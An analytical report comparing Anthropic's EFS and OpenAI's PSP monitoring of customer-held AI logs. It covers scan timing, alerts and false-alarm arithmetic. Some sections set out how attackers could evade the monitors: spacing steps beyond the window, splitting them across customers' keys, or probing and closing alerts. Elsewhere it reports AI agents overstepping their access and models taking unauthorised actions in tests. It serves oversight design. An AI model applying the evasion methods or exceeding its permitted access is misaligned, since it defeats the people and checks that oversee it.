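In Anthropic's September announcement, Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank said this split would let its teams use the most capable models and still meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators. Stripe, a payments company, said it would keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment, where its security controls would govern access and review. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, also wanted alerts to go directly to its security team.

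When the beta opened, Cisco engineer Omar Santos said in a statement published by Help Net Security that advanced AI will spread among security-sensitive organisations only if they can control their data without giving up the safeguards. That is plausible for companies like Cisco, which already have cloud accounts, key management and security staff.

These firms helped to design or promote EFS, and those quoted in September could not yet use it. Their statements explain why they wanted custody but don't show how well it works. Some are also overstated. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, said that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side", but its prompts still have to leave for Claude to answer them.

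Smaller companies may have less to gain, because a company without a security team could find it hard to protect its own bucket as well as Anthropic protects data under the default arrangement. In that arrangement, Anthropic restricts and logs its reviewers' access.

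## How the automated monitoring works and who runs it

Two automated checks cover the insurer's use of Fable 5.2. Real-time classifiers examine each request as it arrives and can block it. The EFS monitor reads the stored log afterwards and raises an alert if it finds a suspicious pattern. Pogorelec explains that customers under Legacy ZDR had only the real-time classifiers.

### Screening each request

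The real-time classifiers are Claude models. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic gives them special instructions or fine-tunes them (trains them further) to recognise particular breaches of its usage policy. It can run several at once during a user's conversation, each to detect one kind of harm. If the claims analyst asked for working ransomware, a classifier for cyber misuse could block the request immediately.

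A classifier may see earlier messages that the program resends, but it does not see previous conversations or those of other users. Anthropic runs the classifiers on all traffic, including that of customers on transitional ZDR. Those customers have no stored logs to monitor, so they depend on the classifiers until they move to EFS.

### From stored log to pattern

In September, Anthropic described the second layer only briefly, as automated systems that "analyze a rolling window of traffic for signals of serious misuse". Press reports add some detail, and arithmetic rules out some designs.

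The scans appear to run on a timer. *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's launch report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives an interval of 15 minutes. Anthropic gives no interval in its September announcement or in *API and data retention*, so the figure depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

The length of the window is also uncertain. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not stated it. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which also cites Bloomberg, reports that customers must keep prompts and responses on their own servers for 30 days. That is probably the upper limit, because the monitor can't read text that the customer has deleted, but the window may be shorter.

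The monitor is very unlikely to reread the whole window on every pass. The company in the earlier cost example adds 100 million new tokens a day and stores 3 billion. Reading all 3 billion every 15 minutes would mean processing 288 billion tokens a day, or 2,880 times the new text. At Fable 5.2's input price, that would cost $2.3 million a day, and Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. A cheaper model would reduce the bill but would still have to process the same amount of text.

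In a more plausible design, the monitor would read only the new records on each pass, make short notes on anything relevant, and compare them with notes from earlier passes. It would return to the full text only when the notes suggested a problem. Magnet, the research system that keeps a running inventory for each user, works similarly, but Anthropic has not confirmed that EFS uses this design.

If the monitor keeps notes, somebody has to store them. An entry such as "asked how the login system works" reveals something about the insurer even without the original prompt. It is unclear whether the "Sealed Safety Data" that Anthropic sends to the customer's storage includes anything the monitor derives from the text.

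The monitor also has to group related requests. Anthropic's stated aim is to correlate data "across time and accounts", and the simplest way is to group requests by credential. This works at the insurer if every employee has a separate credential, but it works badly for a software company that serves thousands of people through a single API key, because a thief's requests would be mixed with everyone else's. If a thief rotated among several employees' credentials, the requests would be split across them, and the monitor would need another link, such as a shared network address or a common target.

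Software companies can give Anthropic information about their end customers through a feature called user profiles, which might help separate one person's requests from another's. But profiles fall outside EFS ZDR, and Anthropic keeps the profile data until the company deletes the profile. Better detection could therefore mean giving Anthropic more information about end customers.

Once the monitor has linked the requests, it can look for a sequence that resembles a known form of misuse, such as the thief mapping the network and then copying data out, or for a departure from normal behaviour, such as the analyst working at night. But a new EFS customer may have no record of normal behaviour. If the insurer comes from transitional ZDR, its log starts empty. If a thief was already using the analyst's credential, the thief's requests would be part of the "normal" behaviour from the start.

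### What the 15-minute interval means

If requests arrive at random times, each waits seven and a half minutes on average for the next scan, and 15 minutes at most. The time the scan takes adds to this delay.

That delay hardly matters for the thief at the insurance company, who sends ten requests a night for two weeks. A shortage of evidence in the first few nights is more likely to delay detection. If the monitor raises an alert at two in the morning and the security staff arrive at eight, the response is delayed by six hours, far longer than the scan interval.

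An AI agent that makes a request every five seconds makes 180 in the 15 minutes between scans, enough to find a password, open a database and copy its contents. The monitor would detect this only afterwards. Even a continuous scan might be too late, as monitors often were in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. To stop a fast attack, the insurer has to rely on the real-time classifiers and on its own limits on what the agent can reach.

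Detecting a slow attack depends on the length of the window. Suppose the monitor raises an alert when it finds six related steps within 30 days. An attacker can avoid the alert by leaving slightly more than six days between steps, so an attack of 60 steps would take almost a year. With a seven-day window, the gap falls to about 34 hours and the same attack would take 12 weeks. Few criminals would wait a year, though a state intelligence service might. A monitor that kept its notes after the text had expired would catch both the year-long and the 12-week attack.

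### What the monitor looks for

Anthropic named the first three of these targets in September, and Pogorelec reported the fourth when the beta opened:

- attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities
- attempts to develop biological capabilities, meaning those useful for weapons
- signs of stolen or leaked credentials
- AI agents that go beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database or an outside system.

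The list may be incomplete, because Anthropic introduced its three examples with the word "including". In the same announcement, Anthropic mentioned fraud among the misuse it had seen but did not name fraud as a target. So the insurer knows some of what the software looks for in its employees' conversations, but not whether it looks for anything else.

Cyber and biological misuse are hard to judge from the text alone because legitimate specialists ask similar questions. A bank's security testers need code that exploits software flaws, and a vaccine company needs to know how a virus spreads. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for organisations that do security work. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an approved organisation that wants to offer a managed security service must describe who operates the model and what its customers receive, and confirm six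 security commitments. If the EFS monitor doesn't take such approvals into account, a security firm could receive many alerts about its ordinary work.

Agents are difficult to monitor for a different reason. Suppose the insurer tells an agent to find out why a claims report loads slowly, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to open the payroll database. An administrator might run the same commands on any working day, and they are wrong here only because nobody asked the agent to look at payroll. To detect this, the monitor has to compare the agent's actions with its instructions and infer what the insurer would have allowed, which is harder when the instructions include something like "do whatever it takes."

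The log is also an incomplete record of what an agent did. When Claude uses its command-line tool, the commands run on the customer's computers. The monitor can read each command and any output it returned, but can't detect other effects on the machine. The insurer would need its own system logs to tell whether payroll data had left the company.

### Who operates the monitor

Who runs the monitoring depends on how the customer buys Claude. Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, and that the data never leaves that provider's environment. On the other platforms in the beta, Anthropic is the "data processor", meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf, so it presumably runs the monitoring too. Wells Fargo's statement that "Anthropic operates the detection" supports this.

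| Platform | Operator of the monitor |
|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Microsoft Foundry | EFS not yet available |

A company that buys Claude through Amazon could therefore have either Amazon or Anthropic reading its log, depending on which of two similarly named services it chose. Anthropic is also the data processor on Foundry, which suggests that it will run the monitor there too.

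Kommersant reports instead that Anthropic's software runs in the customer's cloud. The two accounts would mostly agree if Anthropic supplies the software and Amazon or Google runs it. That fits Sholto Douglas's description in August of "automated systems we provide to you", which The Stack quoted. "The customer's cloud" could also mean the cloud service the customer uses rather than the customer's own account within it.

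It is less clear where the software runs for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. Kommersant's wording suggests that it runs inside the insurer's account, but the other evidence suggests that Anthropic runs it on its own systems and reads the bucket from there. Pogorelec refers to "provider-side access" to conversations. Anthropic's list of possible customer charges includes egress fees but no computing charge, which the insurer would normally pay if the software ran in its own account.

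Anthropic also has a security reason to run the monitor on its own systems. If the monitor ran in the insurer's account, a dishonest administrator there could study it and learn how to avoid it. None of this is conclusive, since a customer could also incur egress fees by downloading its own records. But Kommersant's account is a short summary of another outlet's story, so its wording is weak evidence on a technical detail.

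Where the monitor runs affects how much the insurer must take on trust. If it runs on Anthropic's side, readable text leaves the insurer's account whenever the monitor examines it, and the insurer relies on Anthropic to discard the text afterwards. On Bedrock, the insurer relies on Amazon to discard it.

### Automated access only

Pogorelec reports that, besides keeping their staff out of the conversations, Anthropic and the cloud providers promise not to train models or classifiers on the text. This promise goes further than Anthropic's general commitment in *API and data retention*, which rules out training models on retained data without the customer's express permission but doesn't mention classifiers.

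Anthropic can't train classifiers on the flagged conversations, which makes the monitor harder to improve. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Their decisions are also the best material for improving a detector, but under EFS the insurer's staff make them. Unless customers report their results, the monitor may repeat the same mistake at many companies.

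A regular scanning schedule would make the insurer's audit logs more useful, though they still couldn't prove that staff don't access the records. If the monitor's role normally reads new records every 15 minutes, a large download at an odd time would stand out, and the insurer could ask for an explanation.

The promise about training is harder to check. The insurer could plant invented names and phrases in its log and later test whether a new Claude model reproduced them. A match would be strong evidence of training on the log, but finding none would mean little, because models often fail to reproduce text they have seen only once. The insurer can't query Anthropic's internal classifiers to test them. In practice, it has to rely on its contract and on an independent auditor with access to Anthropic's systems.

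### Attacks spread over several customers

Separate logs help a thief who has several companies' keys. If six related steps trigger an alert, a thief with keys from three insurers can take four steps with each, 12 in all, without triggering an alert.

Anthropic could recover some of this by combining signals from the monitors without collecting the text. Each monitor might send it a count of suspicious steps and a coded version of the network address they came from. If the addresses matched, Anthropic could add the three counts of four together. The method would fail if the thief used a different address for each company, and customers would have to give up control of some information derived from their logs.

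Anthropic does not mention any such pooling in its September announcement or in *API and data retention*. The classifier results it keeps, even under ZDR agreements, do give it one source of signals from many customers. If it also keeps these results under EFS, it could notice that three insurers' accounts had all triggered the cyber classifier in one week. It would not notice an attack made up of requests that no classifier had flagged, which is the kind of attack EFS is meant to catch.

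Kommersant adds that Anthropic will receive a signal about possible threats but won't see the original text. Anthropic's announcement mentions only flags that go to the customer. Even if Anthropic receives a copy of every alert, it can compare only cases that a monitor has already found. In the example of the three insurers, there would be no alerts to compare, so detecting the attack would require the monitors to share signals too weak to trigger an alert.

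The loss is smaller than it first appears because attackers who open their own accounts are unlikely to be on EFS, which customers must apply for and Anthropic must approve. Their traffic stays under the default rule, and Anthropic can still compare the records it holds. This would cover groups like the one that attacked roughly 50 organisations, if they moved to a Covered Model on Anthropic's own platform. Even under the default rule, Anthropic never had a complete view, because data retained on Bedrock and Google Cloud stays with those providers. The main loss is in tracing stolen credentials from one large customer to another, and these credentials are among the most attractive to steal.

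### Published performance

Anthropic's September announcement and *API and data retention* give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the EFS monitor. Anthropic has named the monitor's broad targets but not the criteria for an alert. It has good reason to keep the exact criteria secret, because attackers could use them to stay just below the threshold. But publishing overall error rates would help attackers very little.

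Fable 5 returned in July with a new real-time classifier to stop the jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards) that had led to the US government's order. According to Anthropic's figure, reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate applies to a single known method, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would recognise unfamiliar patterns across weeks of traffic. The nearest public results for that task, such as Magnet's, are much lower.

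The false-alarm rate will largely determine how much work EFS creates. If the insurer has 5,000 users and the monitor wrongly flags one in 200 each month, its staff will investigate 25 innocent colleagues a month, and in most months there will be no thief among its users. Staff who have cleared 25 false alarms may examine the next alert less carefully.

Customers also asked during the consultation whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Anthropic replied that customers control how the data is reviewed and receive the signals directly. This reply explains who handles an alert, but a bank's regulator may also ask how many attacks the monitor misses.

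The insurer could make a rough estimate itself. With Anthropic's agreement, it could hire a security firm to imitate the thief for two weeks and record which day an alert arrived, if one did. One test would reveal only a serious failure. The companies that helped design EFS could learn more by running the same test at many sites and combining the results.

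## Alerts, human review and Anthropic's remaining powers

Suppose the monitor detects the thief at the insurance company. At 2:15 a.m. on the twelfth night after the theft, it links the night-time requests made with the claims analyst's credential and creates an alert record, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The insurer's staff then have to notice the record, work out what happened and stop the misuse.

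### What a Safety Case contains

In EFS, a Safety Case is an alert that software creates after one suspicious pattern has appeared. The name is confusing because engineers already use "safety case" for a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system, such as a railway or an AI model, is safe enough to operate. A developer normally writes that argument before putting the system into use.

Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. Anthropic does not list the fields in its September announcement or in *API and data retention*. To be of any use without the text, the record would need at least to identify the account, the kind of misuse suspected and the stored requests that the monitor linked. An invented case for the stolen credential might look like this:

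| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 417 |
| Created | Night 12, 02:15 |
| Suspected misuse | Stolen credential |
| Account | Claims analyst |
| Period covered | Nights 1 to 12 |
| Linked records | References to 120 stored requests |

Leaving the prompt text out of alerts matters because more people see alerts than see the log. Large companies collect their alerts in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where staff can search them alongside records from computers, networks and login services. Dozens of employees may use the system, and some companies pay an outside firm to monitor it overnight. If the alert quoted the analyst's prompts, all these people could see a policyholder's medical details.

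A case is sensitive even when it includes none of the logged text, because an entry that pairs an employee's name with "suspected development of biological capabilities" could harm an innocent person's career. The insurer therefore has to limit who sees the cases as well as who reads the log.

### From the alert to the stored text

Security teams can retrieve a Safety Case from their cloud storage or through an API, and can feed it into their SIEM, according to Pogorelec. Kommersant describes the system as sending the customer a notification. Unless EFS does send a message, the insurer needs software that checks regularly for new cases and alerts whoever is on duty, including overnight.

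Once the case is in the SIEM, staff can compare it with their other records. Building records might show that the analyst was at home on all 12 nights, while login records show someone using the credential from a foreign network address. That could be enough evidence to cancel the credential without anyone reading a prompt. Anthropic's reviewers would not have had those records under the June rule.

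If the other records don't settle the question, an investigator has to open the bucket, follow the references and read the 120 requests with Claude's answers. That requires permission to read and decrypt the log, which the people watching the SIEM at night probably shouldn't have. The insurer therefore needs a way to pass a case quickly to one of its few authorised investigators.

If the insurer deletes records after 30 days, the investigator will lose the thief's first requests less than three weeks after the case appears. Under the default arrangement, Anthropic can keep flagged data for longer, but an insurer that uses its own bucket has to copy the linked records or suspend their deletion, ideally with a rule that does so automatically as soon as a case arrives.

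If the investigator confirms that the analyst has joined a night-time IT project, the insurer can close the case in its SIEM, but the monitor might open another the next night unless it receives the result. Neither the announcement nor *API and data retention* explains how a customer closes a case or whether it can mark one as a false alarm.

### What Anthropic learns

In September, Anthropic wrote only that flags "go directly to the customer". According to Kommersant's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic receives a signal without the text. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic could receive a copy of a flag even if none of its employees checks the flag before the customer receives it.

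Kommersant's sentence is weak evidence that it does. The newspaper first reports that the system notifies the customer, who then acts alone. It then introduces the remark about a signal with the Russian for "that is", so the remark may be the newspaper's own explanation of the notification rather than a separate fact from Bloomberg.

Where Anthropic runs the monitor, its software creates the case, so its systems must at least process the fact that an alert exists. If Anthropic also operates the API that delivers cases, its servers handle them again when the insurer collects them. Anthropic could count each customer's cases by type without reading a prompt. Neither the announcement nor *API and data retention* explains whether Anthropic keeps such counts or lets employees see them.

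On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, where the cloud provider runs the monitor, Anthropic probably learns nothing about individual alerts unless Amazon or Google passes the information on.

TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described EFS as keeping Anthropic's workers away from potentially sensitive data. In September, Anthropic made the weaker claim that no human review by its employees "is required". Fully automated review is optional, so a customer that moves its logs to its own bucket should check that it has turned on that option too.

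There may be exceptions even then. Help Net Security quotes Scott DePasquale, chief executive of the banks' group that helped design EFS, as saying the group also worked on "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement does not include these conditions. They might cover only the bank's own staff, or they might let an Anthropic employee look in an emergency or at the bank's request.

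Anthropic also gets information from the real-time classifiers, because it keeps their results even under zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. The two-year exception for flagged conversations might give it the text as well. That exception applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the US health privacy law). The exception doesn't mention EFS by name, but *API and data retention* elsewhere calls the EFS arrangement a form of ZDR.

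If the exception covers EFS, Anthropic could keep the text of a single request a classifier flagged, while a pattern the monitor found over two weeks would go only to the insurer. The insurer should ask about this exception before it promises its clients that Anthropic holds none of their data.

### Why regulated firms want their own reviewers

Under the June rule, Anthropic's approved reviewers could read a flagged conversation and decide what it meant. Anthropic did not promise on its June help page to tell the customer about the flag, though eligible organisations could obtain logs showing who had accessed their data. Under EFS, the customer receives the alert and decides what the flagged conversation means.

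Anthropic names three kinds of material that make outside review difficult for regulated firms. The first is privileged legal material. If the insurer's lawyers use Claude to assess the weak points in a case, the other side normally can't demand to see that work in court. But in many legal systems, a company can lose this protection by showing the material to an outsider. A review by a software supplier might have that effect, and most lawyers would prefer not to take the risk.

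Non-public information creates a different problem for banks. A banker who asks Claude to compare bids for a company may reveal a takeover before it is public. Banks restrict this information to employees on a list, who may not trade on it. An Anthropic reviewer who read the conversation would know about the takeover without being on the bank's list.

Drug-safety reports contain health details about patients who became ill after taking a medicine, and drug companies have to report serious cases to regulators within fixed periods. The staff who normally read these reports are trained in privacy and reporting duties.

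In-house reviewers also know the business and can call the analyst, but they have less experience of attacks. Anthropic's reviewers could compare a suspicious conversation with cases from many customers, whereas the insurer's staff may see one AI-assisted intrusion in several years. Some cases will also be outside in-house reviewers' expertise. A drug company can ask one of its own scientists whether a question about a virus is routine, but a law firm handling a biotechnology patent may have nobody who can tell.

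### How many alerts would be false

Serious misuse is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

Suppose the insurer's 5,000 users have a million Claude sessions a month, about ten each per working day, and 10 of the million are malicious. If the monitor detects 90% of the malicious sessions, it produces 9 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it produces about 1,000 false ones:

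999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The share of alerts that are true is then:

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

The monitor has classified 99.9% of all sessions correctly, but more than 99% of its alerts are false alarms. The next table shows how the workload changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming each alert takes half an hour to investigate. All the figures are invented.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Staff time per month |
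|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 505 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% | 55 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 10 hours |

At the highest rate, the insurer would need more than three full-time investigators. If each false alert involved a different employee, it would wrongly suspect a fifth of its workforce every month. At the lowest rate, one employee could deal with all the alerts in little more than a day, and almost half of them would be real.

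Improving detection reduces the workload much less than reducing false alarms does. Detecting all 10 malicious sessions would add only one true alert, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would remove 990 false ones. A stricter threshold for raising an alert reduces false alarms, but it usually also makes the monitor miss more attacks.

That trade may be better than it looks. If all 10 malicious sessions belong to one thief, the insurer needs only one true alert to start investigating. Suppose a strict monitor detects just 30% of malicious sessions. If each detection is independent, the chance that it misses all 10 is:

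0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

In practice, the thief's sessions resemble one another, so a monitor that misses one is more likely to miss the rest. The chance of missing every session would therefore be higher than 2.8%, but probably still well below the 70% chance of missing any one session.

Counting sessions also overstates the number of alerts if EFS combines related activity into one Safety Case. The thief's 10 sessions might produce a single case, as might an innocent employee's 30 unusual sessions. A customer comparing EFS with another monitor would need to know whether each false-alarm rate is per session, per user or per case.

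The Magnet monitor could produce mostly false alerts at the insurer even if it were as accurate there as in its published tests. Most of its flags in those tests were correct, but attacks made up a much larger share of the tests than ten in a million.

### What Anthropic can still do

Anthropic keeps several powers that don't depend on the customer's response. *Covered Models* states that Anthropic's Usage Policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to "all traffic" from customers on transitional ZDR, the temporary permission to use Fable without retention. It gives no indication that these checks end when customers move to EFS.

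When a classifier detects a problem, Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt that steer Claude away from a harmful answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering at all. It can also investigate repeated violations and take action against the account.

These powers require different amounts of evidence. To block a request for ransomware, Anthropic needs only the request and any earlier messages sent with it. To justify closing a large customer's account, it would want evidence of a pattern of misuse, and under EFS the fullest evidence is in the customer's storage bucket. Anthropic may therefore have to rely on its classifier results or ask the customer for the log.

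The *Covered Models* page says that Anthropic can withdraw transitional ZDR, which is a temporary arrangement, but it gives no matching rule for EFS. Anthropic decides which organisations may join EFS, and its contracts very likely also let it remove them.

Anthropic doesn't require customers to respond to a Safety Case, or set a deadline for responding, in the published terms in *Covered Models*, *API and data retention* or the September announcement. Its EFS application page doesn't mention a duty to respond either, though individual contracts may contain one. In the announcement, Anthropic describes the customer's part only by saying that "their people take it from there".

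### A stolen account

The stolen credential is the easiest of the four cases considered here. The insurer receives the alert and can cancel the credential within minutes. No published EFS rule requires it to act quickly, but its own losses give it a strong reason to. Until the insurer acts, Anthropic can block individual requests that its classifiers recognise as harmful.

The insurer has less reason to help anyone else. Anthropic's threat report described criminals who used one company's stolen key to attack other organisations. If the thief did the same here, the insurer's log might name a hospital the thief was trying to break into. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer who read the flagged text could have seen the name and warned the hospital. Under EFS, the insurer's investigator may be the only person who knows, and the published terms do not require the insurer to warn anyone.

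Alerts can also fail if an intruder has stolen a security administrator's credentials. The intruder could read the Safety Case, learn that the monitor had detected the attack, and close the case as a false alarm. Sending each case to two separate teams would make this harder.

### An agent that oversteps

In the earlier example, an AI agent looking into a slow claims report found a password and opened the payroll database. The insurer receives this alert too, and can stop the agent and change the password. A real-time classifier might block some of the agent's later steps. The investigator has to read the agent's instructions as well as its commands, because a careless instruction might have given the agent permission.

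Claude models also overstepped in the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic began to review in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three reported incidents to a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment that let the models reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

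The models ran without their cyber safeguards in all these tests, so customers are less likely to see the same behaviour. But Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, neither of which the insurer can correct.

Anthropic can, but it may never hear about the payroll incident. Once the insurer has secured its database, it has little reason to prepare a report for Anthropic, and the transcript may contain salaries that it doesn't want to share. Neither the September announcement nor *API and data retention* requires customers to report an agent that oversteps. Anthropic therefore risks losing some of the best evidence about how its models behave in real work. It would help if Anthropic and its customers agreed on a way to share transcripts with the confidential details removed, since both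 benefit if the next model doesn't do the same thing.

### A security team that ignores its alerts

Suppose the insurer's staff have closed hundreds of false alarms and stop opening new cases. The Safety Case about the stolen credential stays unopened. The thief keeps sending ten requests a night, or 70 a week, and after 30 days the insurer's deletion rule starts deleting the evidence.

The insurer is still the only party that EFS is certain to alert. Anthropic might be able to tell that nobody has collected a case through its API. It could not tell whether someone had collected the case and ignored it, or whether someone had read it directly from the insurer's bucket. If Anthropic learned of the neglect, it could contact the insurer or threaten to withdraw access, but its published terms don't commit it to doing either.

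The insurer's managers have some legal reason to keep up with Safety Cases. If the thief eventually causes a serious breach, a regulator or a court may ask when the company first knew, and the Safety Case would show the date. The insurer would then have to explain why it had left a warning unread, whereas a company without EFS could say that it had received none.

A response deadline would strengthen this incentive. Anthropic could require customers to open serious cases within, say, 24 hours and report only that they had done so, without sharing prompts or results. Customers would struggle to meet the deadline if the monitor produced a thousand false alerts a month, so Anthropic could reasonably enforce it only if it kept the false-alarm rate low.

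### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

EFS protects least well against a company whose own managers are misusing Claude. Those managers receive the alert and can ignore it, delete the log or revoke the monitor's key. They could also vary their requests and note which patterns produce a Safety Case. Attackers can already learn from real-time classifiers which requests Anthropic blocks, but from Safety Cases these managers could learn how much they can do over several weeks without being noticed.

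Anthropic's control over who joins should keep out most criminal groups, and regulators supervise most of the firms that helped design EFS. Misconduct is more likely to come from a small group inside an approved company. The security team is a particular concern, because its members have the skills to build attack tools and may be the only people who receive the alerts. The company can reduce that risk by sending copies of the cases to its internal auditors.

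Anthropic already allows some software companies that resell access to Claude through their products to offer transitional ZDR to their own eligible business customers, and it said in September that it was working to support such products under EFS. If one of those customers misused Claude, Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement whether the alert would go to the software company or to the customer responsible. The software company could cut the customer off, but it would lose the income.

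If the wrongdoer ignores the alert, Anthropic has to stop the misuse, or the cloud provider does if it runs the service. Anthropic can block requests that its classifiers flag and suspend the account under its Usage Policy. It could also ask for the log and treat a refusal as grounds for suspension. But it would first need a reason to suspect the customer, and its classifiers may not flag an attack made of harmless-looking requests.

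## How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing divides the same work

Like EFS, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) looks for patterns across related requests and lets the customer store the text. But when PSP finds a risk, it also sends OpenAI a short signal. This gives OpenAI a reason to suspect a hostile customer, and OpenAI can act even if the customer does nothing.

### From the August preview to the current terms

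OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. The company already ran automated checks on customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but these judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists risks that such checks can miss, including people who coordinate across accounts and AI agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop.

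Under PSP, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read even flagged text, but a customer can choose to share its records to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR.

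OpenAI promised a technical white paper and the start of the rollout for September. The consultancy post Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* dates the start of a phased rollout to 22 September. The white paper is also out, and OpenAI refers customers to its appendix in the current data terms. Those terms describe three arrangements:

- **ZDR with PSP:** The customer sets up its own storage, and OpenAI monitors automatically.
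- **Private Retention with PSP:** OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Nobody at OpenAI reviews them unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option for storage on its own infrastructure, with encryption keys that the customer would control. Private Retention appears to be that option, but the current terms let OpenAI impose it. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, and Private Retention then applies. The terms don't specify who holds the keys in that case. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention only if it is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity".

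An insurer that chose OpenAI to avoid Anthropic's retention rule would therefore have no guarantee of ZDR on every future model. As under EFS, it would also lose batch jobs and uploaded files, which OpenAI's ZDR doesn't cover.

### A log of selected requests

PSP seems to store an interaction only when a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it, according to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide. The system then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage. Each record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are stored, but no copies of them.

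OpenAI describes a similar selection under Private Retention, where it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. EFS appears to log every request, so the insurer would have a much smaller store of sensitive text to protect with PSP.

The disadvantage is that the monitor may miss a slow attack. The thief in the earlier example sent 140 harmless-looking requests in two weeks. Suppose the classifier refers none of them, the system samples 5% of requests at random, and the monitor needs six of the thief's requests to recognise the pattern. The system would store seven of them on average, with about a 71% chance of storing at least six. At a sampling rate of 1%, that chance falls to 0.3%.

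OpenAI doesn't give the sampling rate in its announcement or data terms. The classifier probably matters more. OpenAI can make it much more sensitive than one that blocks requests, because storing a harmless request has almost no downside, whereas blocking one annoys the user. A sensitive classifier might refer the thief's question about the login system, but it would also refer the same question from the insurer's IT staff. PSP comes closer to keeping a full log as the classifier refers more requests.

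### The two designs compared

The table assumes that the customer stores its own logs, except where it mentions Private Retention.

| | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under Private Retention |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it adds its own key | The customer, if it adds its own key; OpenAI also holds one |
| Where the monitor runs | Amazon's or Google's cloud if they manage the service; otherwise probably Anthropic's systems | Probably OpenAI's systems |
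| Who receives the signal | The customer; possibly Anthropic, without the text | The customer receives the full alert; OpenAI receives the category and severity |
| Who can act | The customer; Anthropic, mainly on its real-time classifiers' results | The customer; OpenAI, on the signal as well as its other checks |

The entry on PSP's keys is based on Convective's statement that, once a customer adds its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. This suggests that reading a record requires both keys. As under EFS, the monitor must still be able to decrypt the text.

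The clearest difference is in who receives the alert. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report from before the EFS announcement, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI, because the customer now holds the case and is the only party certain to receive the alert.

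Anthropic may also receive some kind of signal, so the difference could be smaller than it looks in the table. But OpenAI has said publicly that it will receive one and may act on it, and Anthropic has made no such statement about EFS alerts.

### What OpenAI can do with a signal

If a company's managers were building attack tools, they might be the only people to see the alert under EFS. Under PSP, OpenAI would also learn that their account had triggered a serious cyber alert, and could suspend the account.

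Short of suspension, OpenAI could also move the company to Private Retention, so that the managers no longer control the log, or to Safety Retention, so that OpenAI's staff could read flagged requests. It has to give notice first, which would warn the managers. They might then stop or take their work to another provider, but they could not continue with OpenAI unobserved. Anthropic's published EFS terms contain no comparable steps.

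OpenAI's index could also help it notice if the managers deleted records early. If the monitor couldn't find a record listed in the index, OpenAI would know that something was wrong. Anthropic could build a similar check into EFS, but it hasn't described one.

A category and a severity are still weak grounds for punishing anyone, because they don't distinguish a criminal from a bank's security tester. Most alerts in the earlier example were false, so a provider that suspended every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people.

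One remedy is to wait until signals accumulate. OpenAI does something similar for organisations without ZDR. It may temporarily revoke their access to some models when suspicious cyber activity passes set thresholds. The other remedy is to ask the customer for the text. This lets an honest customer clear up a false alarm, but a dishonest one could hand over only the harmless records. OpenAI could check for missing records against its index. To detect altered text, it would also need the index to hold a fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if the record does.

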